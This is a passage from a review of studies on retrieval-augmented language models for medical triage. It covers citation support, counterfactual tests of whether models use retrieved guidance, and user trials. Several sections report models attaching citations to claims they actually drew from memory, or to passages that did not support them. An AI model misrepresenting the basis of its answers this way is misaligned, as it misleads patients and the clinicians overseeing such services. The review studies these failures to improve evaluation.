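| Vach and colleagues | Two guidelines | 85 written by two radiologists | The right passage in the top 5 for 75% of machine-written queries | Correct: 20.0% and 57.6% (GPT-4o-mini) |

The breadth of the corpus explains some of the disagreement. In a corpus of tens of millions of documents, many passages share a patient's words without answering the question, as in the poison ivy example. But breadth can't explain all of it, because the system with 300 guidelines did much better than the one with two.

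The type of question seems to matter at least as much. Kim's team used the same corpus for all questions and found that 28% of passages were relevant for patients' questions but only 15% for the long exam cases. Bergamaschi and colleagues found a similar gap between treatment questions and cases whose symptoms could fit many conditions. The Turing Institute's NHS page system also often missed the right page, even though its corpus was small and curated.

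The results also depend on who wrote the questions. To test the NICE search, Lewis and colleagues gave a language model one chunk of a guideline at a time and asked for a question that the chunk would answer. Such a question tends to use the chunk's vocabulary, and the corpus always contains the answer. They found that when the search failed, the query was usually too vague. Patients often write vague queries, and they don't know which guideline applies to them.

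Retrieval could also help more in the guideline studies. Of Vollmer's 50 questions, 17 were about details such as the strength of a recommendation, which a model is unlikely to get right without the guideline's text. Only five were patient cases. The reference answers also came from the guideline, so a model that had it was bound to have an advantage. As with the ALLMTS scenarios, such a test measures how well a system follows its guideline. Kim's experts judged answers against doctors' answers and general medical knowledge, much of which GPT-4o could already supply without retrieval.

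None of these studies changed the corpus while keeping the questions and the model the same, so they can't properly separate the effects of breadth, question type and authorship. Question type and authorship together probably account for more than breadth. A triage service combines a narrow corpus with the kind of question that searches handle worst, so its retrieval is likely to fall well below the NICE system's 99%.

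The models Kim tested are also old by now. Newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, though they still can't use a passage that the search didn't find. GPT-4o was already better at this than Llama. When Llama cited an irrelevant passage instead of a relevant one, the accuracy of its statements fell from 94% to 86%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 97% to 95%.

### How often citations support the claims

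Other studies audit the citations. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated system that writes medical questions and checks whether the sources a model cites support its statements. Its judgments agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. According to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the study's main result was that at least half of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that models with retrieval had this problem too, even when their links worked.

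A similar audit in September 2026 covered AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini writes above its search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,474 overviews for health questions and used a classifier to compare 12,175 statements with the pages they cited. The classifier found support for 47.1% of the statements. It agreed with human coders on 81% of a sample of 100 statements but was stricter overall, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). About a fifth of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake that none of the cited pages gave.

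Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, rather than on the open web that Google's overviews draw on. The models answered 222 synthetic questions and had to back each claim with a word-for-word quote from the guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. A language model made these judgements. Two of the paper's authors also labelled 70 cases. They agreed with each other at 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and with the model at 0.86 and 0.81.

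Most of the unsupported details weren't made up. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, but the quote it gave didn't include the 12-week start. When Zhang's team searched the sections each model had read, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. Across all 14 models, the quotes contradicted only 2 of 7,049 claims.

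A narrow corpus seems to prevent most outright contradictions, but short quotes often leave out details that matter for triage, such as time limits. Showing the whole advice section would help with this, but it wouldn't correct claims that overstate the strength of a recommendation, for instance by changing "should" to "must". Opus 5 overstated recommendations in this way in 40 of its 645 claims with quotes. In a triage answer, a similar change could make an appointment sound more or less urgent than it is in the guidance.

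### Missing advice

Checking citations can't reveal what an answer leaves out, because a missing warning has no citation to check. In the NICE study, most of the answers that clinicians marked as unsafe were incomplete, for example omitting some of the criteria for cancer screening. The automated faithfulness measure did not detect these omissions. It also marked down a correct answer about thyroid tests because its judge misread the indentation of a line in the guideline.

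To detect omissions, a reviewer needs a list of what the answer should contain. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade overviews against lists that physicians had written for each question. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost. The lists also named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews that could be checked for such claims contained at least one. The overviews did better on emergency referral, sending the person to care with appropriate urgency for 94.9% of 413 questions and failing to do so for about 21.

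Few studies of medical retrieval systems check for these problems. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies published from January 2024 to May 2026:

| What the study did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Evaluated the search separately from the answers | 47 of 157 (30%) |
| Checked whether retrieved evidence supported the answers | 41 of 157 (26%) |
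| Checked whether citations were correct | 12 of 157 (8%) |
| Tested how the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 (6%) |
| Formally evaluated safety | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| Reported agreement between human raters | 26 of the 94 that used them (28%) |

Scoring only final answers doesn't show whether an error came from retrieving the wrong passage or misreading the right one, and the two need different fixes. Another concern is that many studies rely on experts to judge whether statements are true but don't report how far those experts agreed. Kim's experts agreed only moderately on such judgements. Lewis and colleagues, for instance, give only their clinicians' average scores. The NICE study also didn't test whether the system would decline questions that the guidelines don't cover, although the system was instructed to do so.

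### Support without use

Comparing an answer with its sources can sometimes show that the model relied on memory. In Kim's study, when none of the retrieved passages supported a must-have statement, GPT-4o still included it 62% of the time. It must have drawn most of these statements from what it learned in training. Without any passages, it included the same statements 64% of the time, so the failed search made little difference to whether they appeared. This fallback is useful in a general medical assistant, but it is a fault in a service that promises to answer only from approved guidance, even when the statements are true.

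Even when a passage supports a claim, experts can't tell from reading it whether the model used it, so the citation may still be unfaithful. The audit of Google's overviews found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported its statements and its score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% against 39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mainly from its weights, or write the answer first and then look for matching pages. The pages may also be out of date or disagree with medical consensus, which would weaken the relationship even if Gemini had used them.

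## Experiments that alter the guidance to see what the model relies on

Comparing an answer with its source can show that the two agree, but not that the model used the source. To test that, researchers change a fact in the retrieved text and ask the same question again, a method called counterfactual substitution. If the new answer contains the changed fact, the model relied on the text. If it repeats the original fact, the model relied on memory.

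Under the nurses' protocol for abdominal pain in women, constant pain lasting more than two hours usually means going to an emergency department or urgent care centre. A tester can change "two hours" to "six hours" in a test copy, then enter a patient with four hours of constant pain, who meets the original threshold but not the edited one. If the model reads the test copy and still advises her to go to hospital because of how long the pain has lasted, it got that threshold from somewhere else.

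The patient's details have to fall between the two thresholds. Pain lasting one hour or eight hours would get the same answer from both copies, so it wouldn't show whether the model followed the edit. It also makes sense to test edits that make the advice less urgent as well as more urgent, because a model that sends nearly everyone to hospital would seem to follow any edit that made the advice more urgent.

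### Supported and faithful citations

The distinction between supported and faithful citations comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Suppose a model makes a statement $s$ and cites a document $a$. The citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- $a$ is one of the documents the system retrieved
- $a$ supports $s$
- $a$ had a causal effect on the model's producing $s$

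A supported citation has to meet only the second condition. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees, which makes the citation supported but not faithful. Earlier work often used "faithfulness" to mean support alone, as in the automated faithfulness score in the NICE guideline study.

Two tests follow from the definition. Changing the relevant text should change the answer or make the model rely on something else, and adding irrelevant text should not change the citation. Wallat's team ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They copied a short phrase from an answer into a different document and asked again. The new answer cited that document in 57% of cases when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it before, and in 12% when the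 document was random. Both figures count only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

### Citations that follow a few copied words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this test with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in its input.

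Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. These counts include only passages that the model had not cited for the claim before the edit, so the pasted words must have caused the change. The researchers also pasted words into passages that the model already cited for another sentence. In 79% to 90% of those records, the answer still cited the altered passage somewhere, compared with 100% without the pasted words, so these high figures don't show that the pasted words attracted citations.

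Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search models that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The reward was mainly for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original. Two showed no significant difference, and the third was worse by 3 percentage points on one of the four question sets. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about 7 points. This makes sense, because the reward didn't depend on which passage the model cited. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to the reward, so that a model loses credit when its citation follows the pasted words, but they haven't tried it.

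The test shows that a few matching words can be enough to make a model cite a passage, which is a good reason not to treat the citation as a record of how the model reached its answer. A change in citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the Joker answer may well have come from the Ledger article both times. The episode summary did contain the pasted words, so a model that cites them could be following an instruction to answer from the passages. The search models also had to work from five fixed passages, whereas they normally run their own searches.

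### Answers that keep the original fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used counterfactual substitution to find out where the answers came from. Six open models answered 800 general-knowledge questions, given five retrieved passages for each. When an answer and its passages shared a number, usually a year, the researchers replaced it with a different number throughout the passages and asked again. They discarded cases where the new answer contained neither number, and most cases where it contained both.

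In one example, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1977, the true year, but cited three of those passages. In another, it followed the edited text and gave the wrong release date for the first iPhone, 29 June 1967.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 |
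| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% |

Within the Qwen family, the share of claims that came from memory tended to rise with model size, probably because larger models have memorized more. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 13.2% when the model could produce the right number without any passages and 2.9% when it couldn't. Factors other than size also matter, since the Llama model had a higher share than a Qwen model almost twice as large. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the text, so a reader can't use a missing citation as a warning.

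The rates depend heavily on how the researchers made the edits. Their first version left the original year in the passage titles, where a model could still read it, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% after they corrected this. Anyone who edits a triage threshold for a test would likewise have to change it in every heading, summary and related page that repeats it.

The size of the edit also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false year was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model that rejects an impossible date is arguably behaving well, so the small edits probably give the better estimate of ordinary reliance on memory. With small edits, the 14-billion-parameter model answered from memory 8.5% of the time.

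Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect claims made from memory with entailment classifiers, small models that judge whether a passage supports a statement. The classifiers did no better than chance on any of the six models. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check.

In unedited text, no comparison of answer and source can reveal which came first. But that doesn't fully explain this experiment, because the researchers had removed the true number from the passages, so the cited passages no longer supported the memory claims. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 memory claims and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the text. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the classifier gave the memory claims higher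 support scores on average. So the experiment also shows that these classifiers can miss a changed number. This is worrying for triage, where a changed number may be the only error, and it is a reason to match thresholds exactly.

These rates shouldn't be applied to triage. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The questions were about general knowledge, and the facts were mostly dates, which a model has either memorized or not. Advice about urgency is different because a model can have learned broadly that a symptom is serious without memorizing any particular rule. The experiments also included long explanations and lists, but few of those answers contained a number that could be edited, and only seven memory claims turned up. A service can still run the test itself, even on a commercial model, because editing a page and asking again requires no access to the model's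 internals.

### Evidence that no one should believe

A model that always followed its text would follow it even when the text was wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedCounterFact, a test of 809 altered questions made from 203 originals. Each original compared a treatment with an alternative and came with the clinical trials needed to answer it. The researchers replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trials, with a made-up word, a real treatment for something else, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin.

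All nine models tested, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, mostly reported whatever the altered trials had found, as if the treatment were genuine. For the poisons and drugs, up to 80% of outputs showed no sign of recognising a problem. Some models explained the problem away, and one suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Without the trials, the models answered "uncertain" more often, so they had some relevant knowledge that the evidence overrode. Even when the models were prompted to be sceptical, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was as much as 13 percentage points higher for the fake treatments than for the real ones. Neither model size nor medical training made a clear difference.

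A fair objection is that the questions asked what the given studies showed, and reporting that heroin did better than a placebo in a supplied trial is not the same as recommending heroin. Mo and colleagues don't argue that models should always reject such evidence, but they are right that a competent clinician would at least question it. A triage prompt that tells a model to answer only from the corpus creates a similar situation. Realistic errors in a corpus, such as a wrong time limit, would also be much harder to notice than a bowling ball.

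More realistic errors appear in Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*. Their test has 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help with weight loss, and 920 pairs of web documents. In each pair, one document agrees with the scientific evidence and the other contradicts it. These are some of the models' accuracies:

| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
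|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

A correct document raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 20 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 13. The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored nearly as well as the models did without documents. The prompts included an instruction to answer from the supplied text, so a model that followed an incorrect document was doing as instructed.

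The same model can fail to use a correct document and be misled by an incorrect one. When given a correct document, Llama-3.1-8B still got wrong 66.5% of the questions it had missed without one. When given an incorrect document, it got wrong 58.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without one. For Meditron3-8B, which is the same Llama model with further medical training, the figures were 38.3% and 31.9%. The researchers attribute the first kind of error to over-reliance on memory. Some of these errors probably came from confusion instead, since the documents averaged over 2,000 words and Llama did worse with correct documents than with none.

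### Documents that disagree

When GPT-4o received both documents, its accuracy was 13 points higher if the correct one came first. In a retrieval system, the order usually depends on search scores, so a slightly different description of the same symptoms could swap two conflicting pages and change the advice. Meditron3-8B's accuracy, however, was almost identical in either order.

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of contradictions on a larger scale in *Contradictions in Context*. They gave five models abstracts of research papers, asked them questions about 1,476 medicines and compared the answers with official Australian patient leaflets. According to the paper's results table, word overlap between the answers and leaflets was about 13% lower with the most contradictory abstracts than with those most similar to the question (the paper's text gives 18.2%).

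This is weak evidence about contradiction, because word overlap doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, and overlap was also about 9% lower with the least contradictory abstracts. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from replacing the best-matching abstracts, whether or not the replacements disagreed with one another.

Approved guidelines can disagree too. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). NICE's 2021 guideline reversed its earlier one and rules out graded exercise and cognitive behavioural therapy as primary treatments. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, reports a short-term benefit from the behavioural therapy, after judging the same trial differently. A system that retrieves only one of these documents will give a confident answer that its citation supports, without mentioning the dispute.

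ARCagent has a hand-written list of four such conflicts, with phrases that signal when a question touches on one. If the retrieved passages take different positions, the software instructs the model to present both and name the source of each. On questions about conflicts, the full system scored 92.5%. A version that put retrieval first, without this conflict handling, scored 86.2%, and the same model without retrieval scored 87.6%. Ordinary retrieval therefore didn't help with conflicts, but the list apparently did. This evidence is limited because the system and its test cover the same known disputes and a small language model scored the answers. A hand-written list also can't cover conflicts that nobody has noticed.

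Chen argues that such a knowledge base should include superseded guidelines so that the system can explain how advice has changed. Including them may help a clinician who asks about the history of a treatment, but it seems unwise for public triage because models in an earlier experiment did worse with a superseded edition than with no guidance.

### Guidance trained into the model

A service might also train a model on its guidance and then retrieve the same guidance when a patient writes in. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, tested this combination with 178 official Brazilian guidelines. They had four language models rewrite the guidelines in several formats, then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting text, about 70 million tokens. One test consisted of true statements and false ones, each of which changed a detail such as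 a dose or a monitoring interval.

The original model judged 90.0% of these statements correctly when given passages from a keyword search. The trained model judged only 73.9% correctly with the same kind of search, little better than its 71.1% without retrieval. Abonizio and colleagues infer that the training made the model partly override the retrieved text. Further training by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised the score with retrieval to 95.3%.

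The inference is plausible but uncertain. On open-ended questions, the trained model with retrieval did better than the original with retrieval (88.3% against 58.2% with keyword search), which suggests it wasn't ignoring the passages. The training had also damaged the model in other ways. Its score on a separate test of following instructions fell by about 10 points, and training on the guidelines had made models more inclined to answer "true". The reward didn't check whether the model had used a passage, so reinforcement learning may have restored its ability to give a proper verdict instead of teaching it to use the text. A more lightly trained version, using rewritten text from only one model, scored 89.0% with retrieval, so the amount of training seems to matter.

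The memory and the retrieved text came from the same guidelines, so the study doesn't show what would happen after an update. A triage service should worry about this because if it trains a model on this year's thresholds and changes one next year, the old threshold will still be in the weights. Rerunning the substitution test after each round of training would show whether the model still follows changes to the text.

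### Obeying the corpus and catching its errors

These two failures are hard to fix together because most ways of making a model follow its text more closely will also make it follow mistakes in the text. Consider only the cases where the text and the model's memory disagree, and where one of them is right. Let $g$ be the share of these cases in which the text is right, and $f$ the probability that the model follows the text. The share of correct answers is

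$$gf+(1-g)(1-f)=(1-g)+f(2g-1)$$

When $g$ is above one half, increasing $f$ always raises accuracy. A carefully maintained corpus should be right far more often than a model's memory, so following the corpus is better on average. But an error in the corpus then reaches patients with the same high probability $f$. If $g=0.98$ and the model always follows the corpus ($f=1$), 98% of its answers in these cases are right, and it repeats the corpus's errors in the other 2%.

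To do better, a model has to follow correct text more often than incorrect text, which is possible to some degree. Meditron3-8B made better use of correct documents than the Llama model it was based on and was also harder to mislead. Models were less likely to follow the larger edits in *Cited but Unused* than the small ones. More capable models may therefore ease the problem.

A model can judge only whether the text is plausible, and plausibility is a poor guide to errors in triage guidance. The NHS page on deep vein thrombosis raised its threshold for risky journeys from three hours to four. A model that learned the earlier version would disagree with the current page, just as it would if the threshold were still three hours and someone had typed four by mistake. Only the publisher's records can distinguish an update from a typing error. A model's disagreement with the text is therefore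 a reason for a person to check the text, but not a good reason for the model to replace it.

### Comparing answers with and without the text

One proposed way to detect claims that a model makes from memory is to run it both with and without the retrieved passages. Abbas and colleagues found that this comparison worked best of the ten methods they tested. They measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed number. Given one claim from memory and one from the text, the method ranked the memory claim as more suspicious about 79% of the time, averaged over six models, where chance is 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure fell from 76% to 67% when the method checked every number in the answer instead of only the disputed one.

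Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $p$ be the share of flagged claims that really came from memory, and let missing such a claim cost $c$ times as much as a false alarm. The average gain from each flag is

$$pc-(1-p)=p(1+c)-1$$

which is positive only if $p>1/(1+c)$. If the two mistakes cost the same, more than half of the flags must be right, and the best result for any model was 45%. If a miss is five times as costly, one correct flag in six is enough to break even. At that ratio, the method reduced the total cost by 46% for the largest Qwen model, but only by flagging 35% of its claims. A nurse could hardly review that many in a live service.

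The method detects whether a model can supply a fact without the passages, but not whether it relied on that ability when answering. Qwen2.5-7B could supply the right number without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited text for 191 of them. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

A service can make a cruder comparison with any model by asking for a disposition with and without the guidance. If the two agree, the comparison doesn't show where the advice came from. If they differ, the model's memory, the retrieved page or the guidance itself may be wrong. This seems more useful for auditing the corpus before release than for judging live answers, partly because clinicians would check each statement once instead of once per patient. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of a corpus's 10,000 statements are wrong, and that the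 model disagrees with nine of those and with 5% of the correct ones. Clinicians would have to check about 510 statements to find nine errors, so disagreement can be worth investigating even when the text is nearly always right.

### Flagging conflicts to a person

In *Cited but Unused*, the largest Qwen model pointed out conflicts without being asked in about a quarter of its cases. The other models almost never did. For example, when the passages gave 2029 for the last season of *Jersey Shore*, the Qwen model repeated the date but added that it could be an error. It pointed out conflicts in only 7.9% of cases when the edits were small, although those are the changes a reader would most need help noticing.

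Mo and colleagues had a second model mark implausible or dangerous evidence, then gave its warnings to two small models along with the trials. The small models mentioned problems more often and were slightly more uncertain, but they still tended to accept the evidence. Showing them their own earlier answers, written without the trials, made little further difference. A warning therefore needs to trigger something outside the model, such as a clinician's review or a rule in the software.

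ARCagent presents both sides of a conflict, which suits a clinician who can weigh them but not someone with chest pain who has to decide whether to call an ambulance. Conflicts are easier to handle in triage because its dispositions can be ranked by urgency. Nurses who need two protocols for one caller already give the more urgent disposition, and software can apply the same rule immediately while a person looks into the conflict. If one page is out of date, however, the rule would select the old advice whenever it was more urgent, so the system should remove superseded versions before comparing dispositions.

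### Taking the decision out of free text

The most direct way to prevent a model from using a remembered threshold is to have code apply the threshold instead. Systems such as ALLMTS already choose the disposition in code, but the model still answers each question in the protocol. If a question asks whether constant pain has lasted more than two hours, the model could answer from a remembered rule even after someone changes the question to say six. A stricter design would have the model extract only the duration, such as "four hours", and leave the comparison to code. Changing the threshold would then always change the result for a patient whose duration falls between the old and new values.

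This design keeps the model's memory from influencing that one decision, but the code will also apply a wrong threshold exactly as written. If someone types twelve hours instead of two, it will apply twelve to every patient, without any check by a model. However, the threshold is now a single number that clinicians can read and test before release, using cases just above and just below it.

The substitution test would still be useful for the text the model writes. If the threshold changed from two hours to six, the code could choose the right disposition while the model still wrote that pain lasting over two hours needs hospital care. A patient who reads both may not know which to follow. Showing the approved advice word for word, with the same code inserting the threshold, would prevent this.

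## Trials and services with real users

A triage system that follows its guidance exactly can still give the wrong advice if the patient leaves out a symptom, and patients may not follow the advice even when it is right. Tests with written cases or simulated patients mostly miss both problems.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults in the autumn of 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone at home with symptoms, whose causes ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right disposition: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the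 conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to decide what to mention.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and each person worked through up to two scenarios. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

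| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants' final answers were worse than the models' own. In the chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right disposition. The controls had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and did about as well on dispositions. Across all four groups, 43.0% of dispositions were right, compared with 20% from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

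Accuracy in identifying conditions fell from about 95% for the models alone to under 35% when people used them, but a triage service depends more on the disposition. The models alone chose the right disposition 56.3% of the time on average. Accuracy was about 12 points lower when people used them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for Llama 3. Much of the poor triage therefore came from the models themselves, which are now old and had no triage protocol to work from. Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues think it's unclear whether their users would benefit.

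The control group's result suggests that a trusted corpus is not enough by itself. Many of these people were in effect reading approved NHS guidance for themselves, and they still chose the wrong disposition more often than not. Someone has to apply the guidance to the case, and most members of the public aren't good at that.

Nobody in the trial was ill, and people paid £2.25 to imagine a severe headache may describe it less carefully or more calmly than people who have one. The trial is therefore better evidence of how conversations fail than of how often they would fail in a live service.

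### Where the conversations broke down

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one. This gap may understate the loss, since some participants could have named a condition from their own knowledge.

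The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

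Two people using GPT-4o described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an inconsistent response to similar messages, but only the person sent to emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of a bleed. A nurse would have asked the other person how the headache began. Even without that detail, the advice to lie down was dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

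Participants also had trouble using what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Some of the advice was confused. In one conversation, the model gave someone in the UK an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number.

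Retrieval alone wouldn't fix either problem. A system that searches its corpus and answers the first message has the same partial account, and it may offer the same list of possibilities. A protocol, by contrast, makes the system ask about each red flag and then give one disposition. Some trial evidence suggests that structured questions help. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a randomised trial by Kopka and colleagues, a symptom checker raised laypeople's triage accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Its users changed their minds about urgency more often than people using a general-purpose language model (27% against 17%).

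Another possible remedy is to teach patients how to use chatbots. Flashman (2026) argues for this in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, partly because people at workshops held by the charity Patient Safety Learning repeatedly said that patients now ask chatbots what they used to ask Google. Lessons might help people who will use commercial products whatever the NHS does. For a triage service, they seem a poor substitute for having the service ask better questions, since people can use NHS 111 without training.

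The Oxford team also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose the wrong one. Scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be easy for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. This weakens several triage results that relied on patients played or written by language models, including those for the flowchart system, the simulated calls about eye problems and Verily's assistant.

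### The group with retrieval, and the question of citations

Command R+ was the only model in the trial that used retrieval. The researchers chose it because it searches the open internet before answering. It had no fixed corpus, so it was closer to Google's AI Overviews than to a service built on approved pages.

The results for Command R+ give little sign that search helped. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in more conversations than the other models did, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average, and their dispositions were about as accurate as the controls'. Those users were also less confident in their answers than the controls, so retrieval doesn't seem to have made people overconfident. The trial can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because Command R+ also differs from GPT-4o and Llama 3 in its training, and no group used Command R+ with search turned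 off.

Bean and colleagues don't report whether anyone in their trial opened the pages cited in an answer, or whether a link made a wrong answer more convincing. Cotte's study of a Portuguese app and Google's study in a Boston clinic don't report this either, and neither describes a model confined to approved guidance. These three studies are therefore not evidence that citations protect patients.

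Linking to the cited page could help or harm patients. A patient who opens the page might notice that the answer softened the page's advice, but one who checks an answer drawn from the wrong page will be reassured. A direct test would give people the same wrong disposition with and without a link to a genuine page, then record who opened the link and who followed the advice. The test would need to include both kinds of error.

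### A supervised chatbot in a Boston clinic

Google has tested AMIE, a medical chatbot built on its Gemini 2.5 models, with unwell patients at a large primary care practice in Boston. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. *The Lancet* has since published the study, as Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

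Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It took a history and suggested possible diagnoses. If asked, it also suggested next steps to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary. Of the 100 patients who finished the chat, 98 also attended the appointment. Eight weeks later, doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%.

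Physicians who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. Patients never saw AMIE's plans, so the study doesn't show what people would do with its advice if they had nobody else to ask.

A physician watched every chat live over a video call and could stop it for any of four reasons, including a risk of clinical harm. None of the 100 chats had to stop. With no events in $n$ independent cases, the highest rate $p$ that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies

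$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 chats, that is about 3%. The result is encouraging for a first clinic study, but it is compatible with about one dangerous conversation in every 34 patients.

It also provides very little evidence about emergencies, because the clinic's staff had already screened those out. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint, and participants needed a computer, not just a phone. Even in this group, Brodeur and colleagues counted three times when supervisors spoke up: once to ask more about a patient's symptoms and rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when a patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it mistook a past operation for an upcoming one. An unsupervised service would have had nobody to add the emergency advice. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took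 medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

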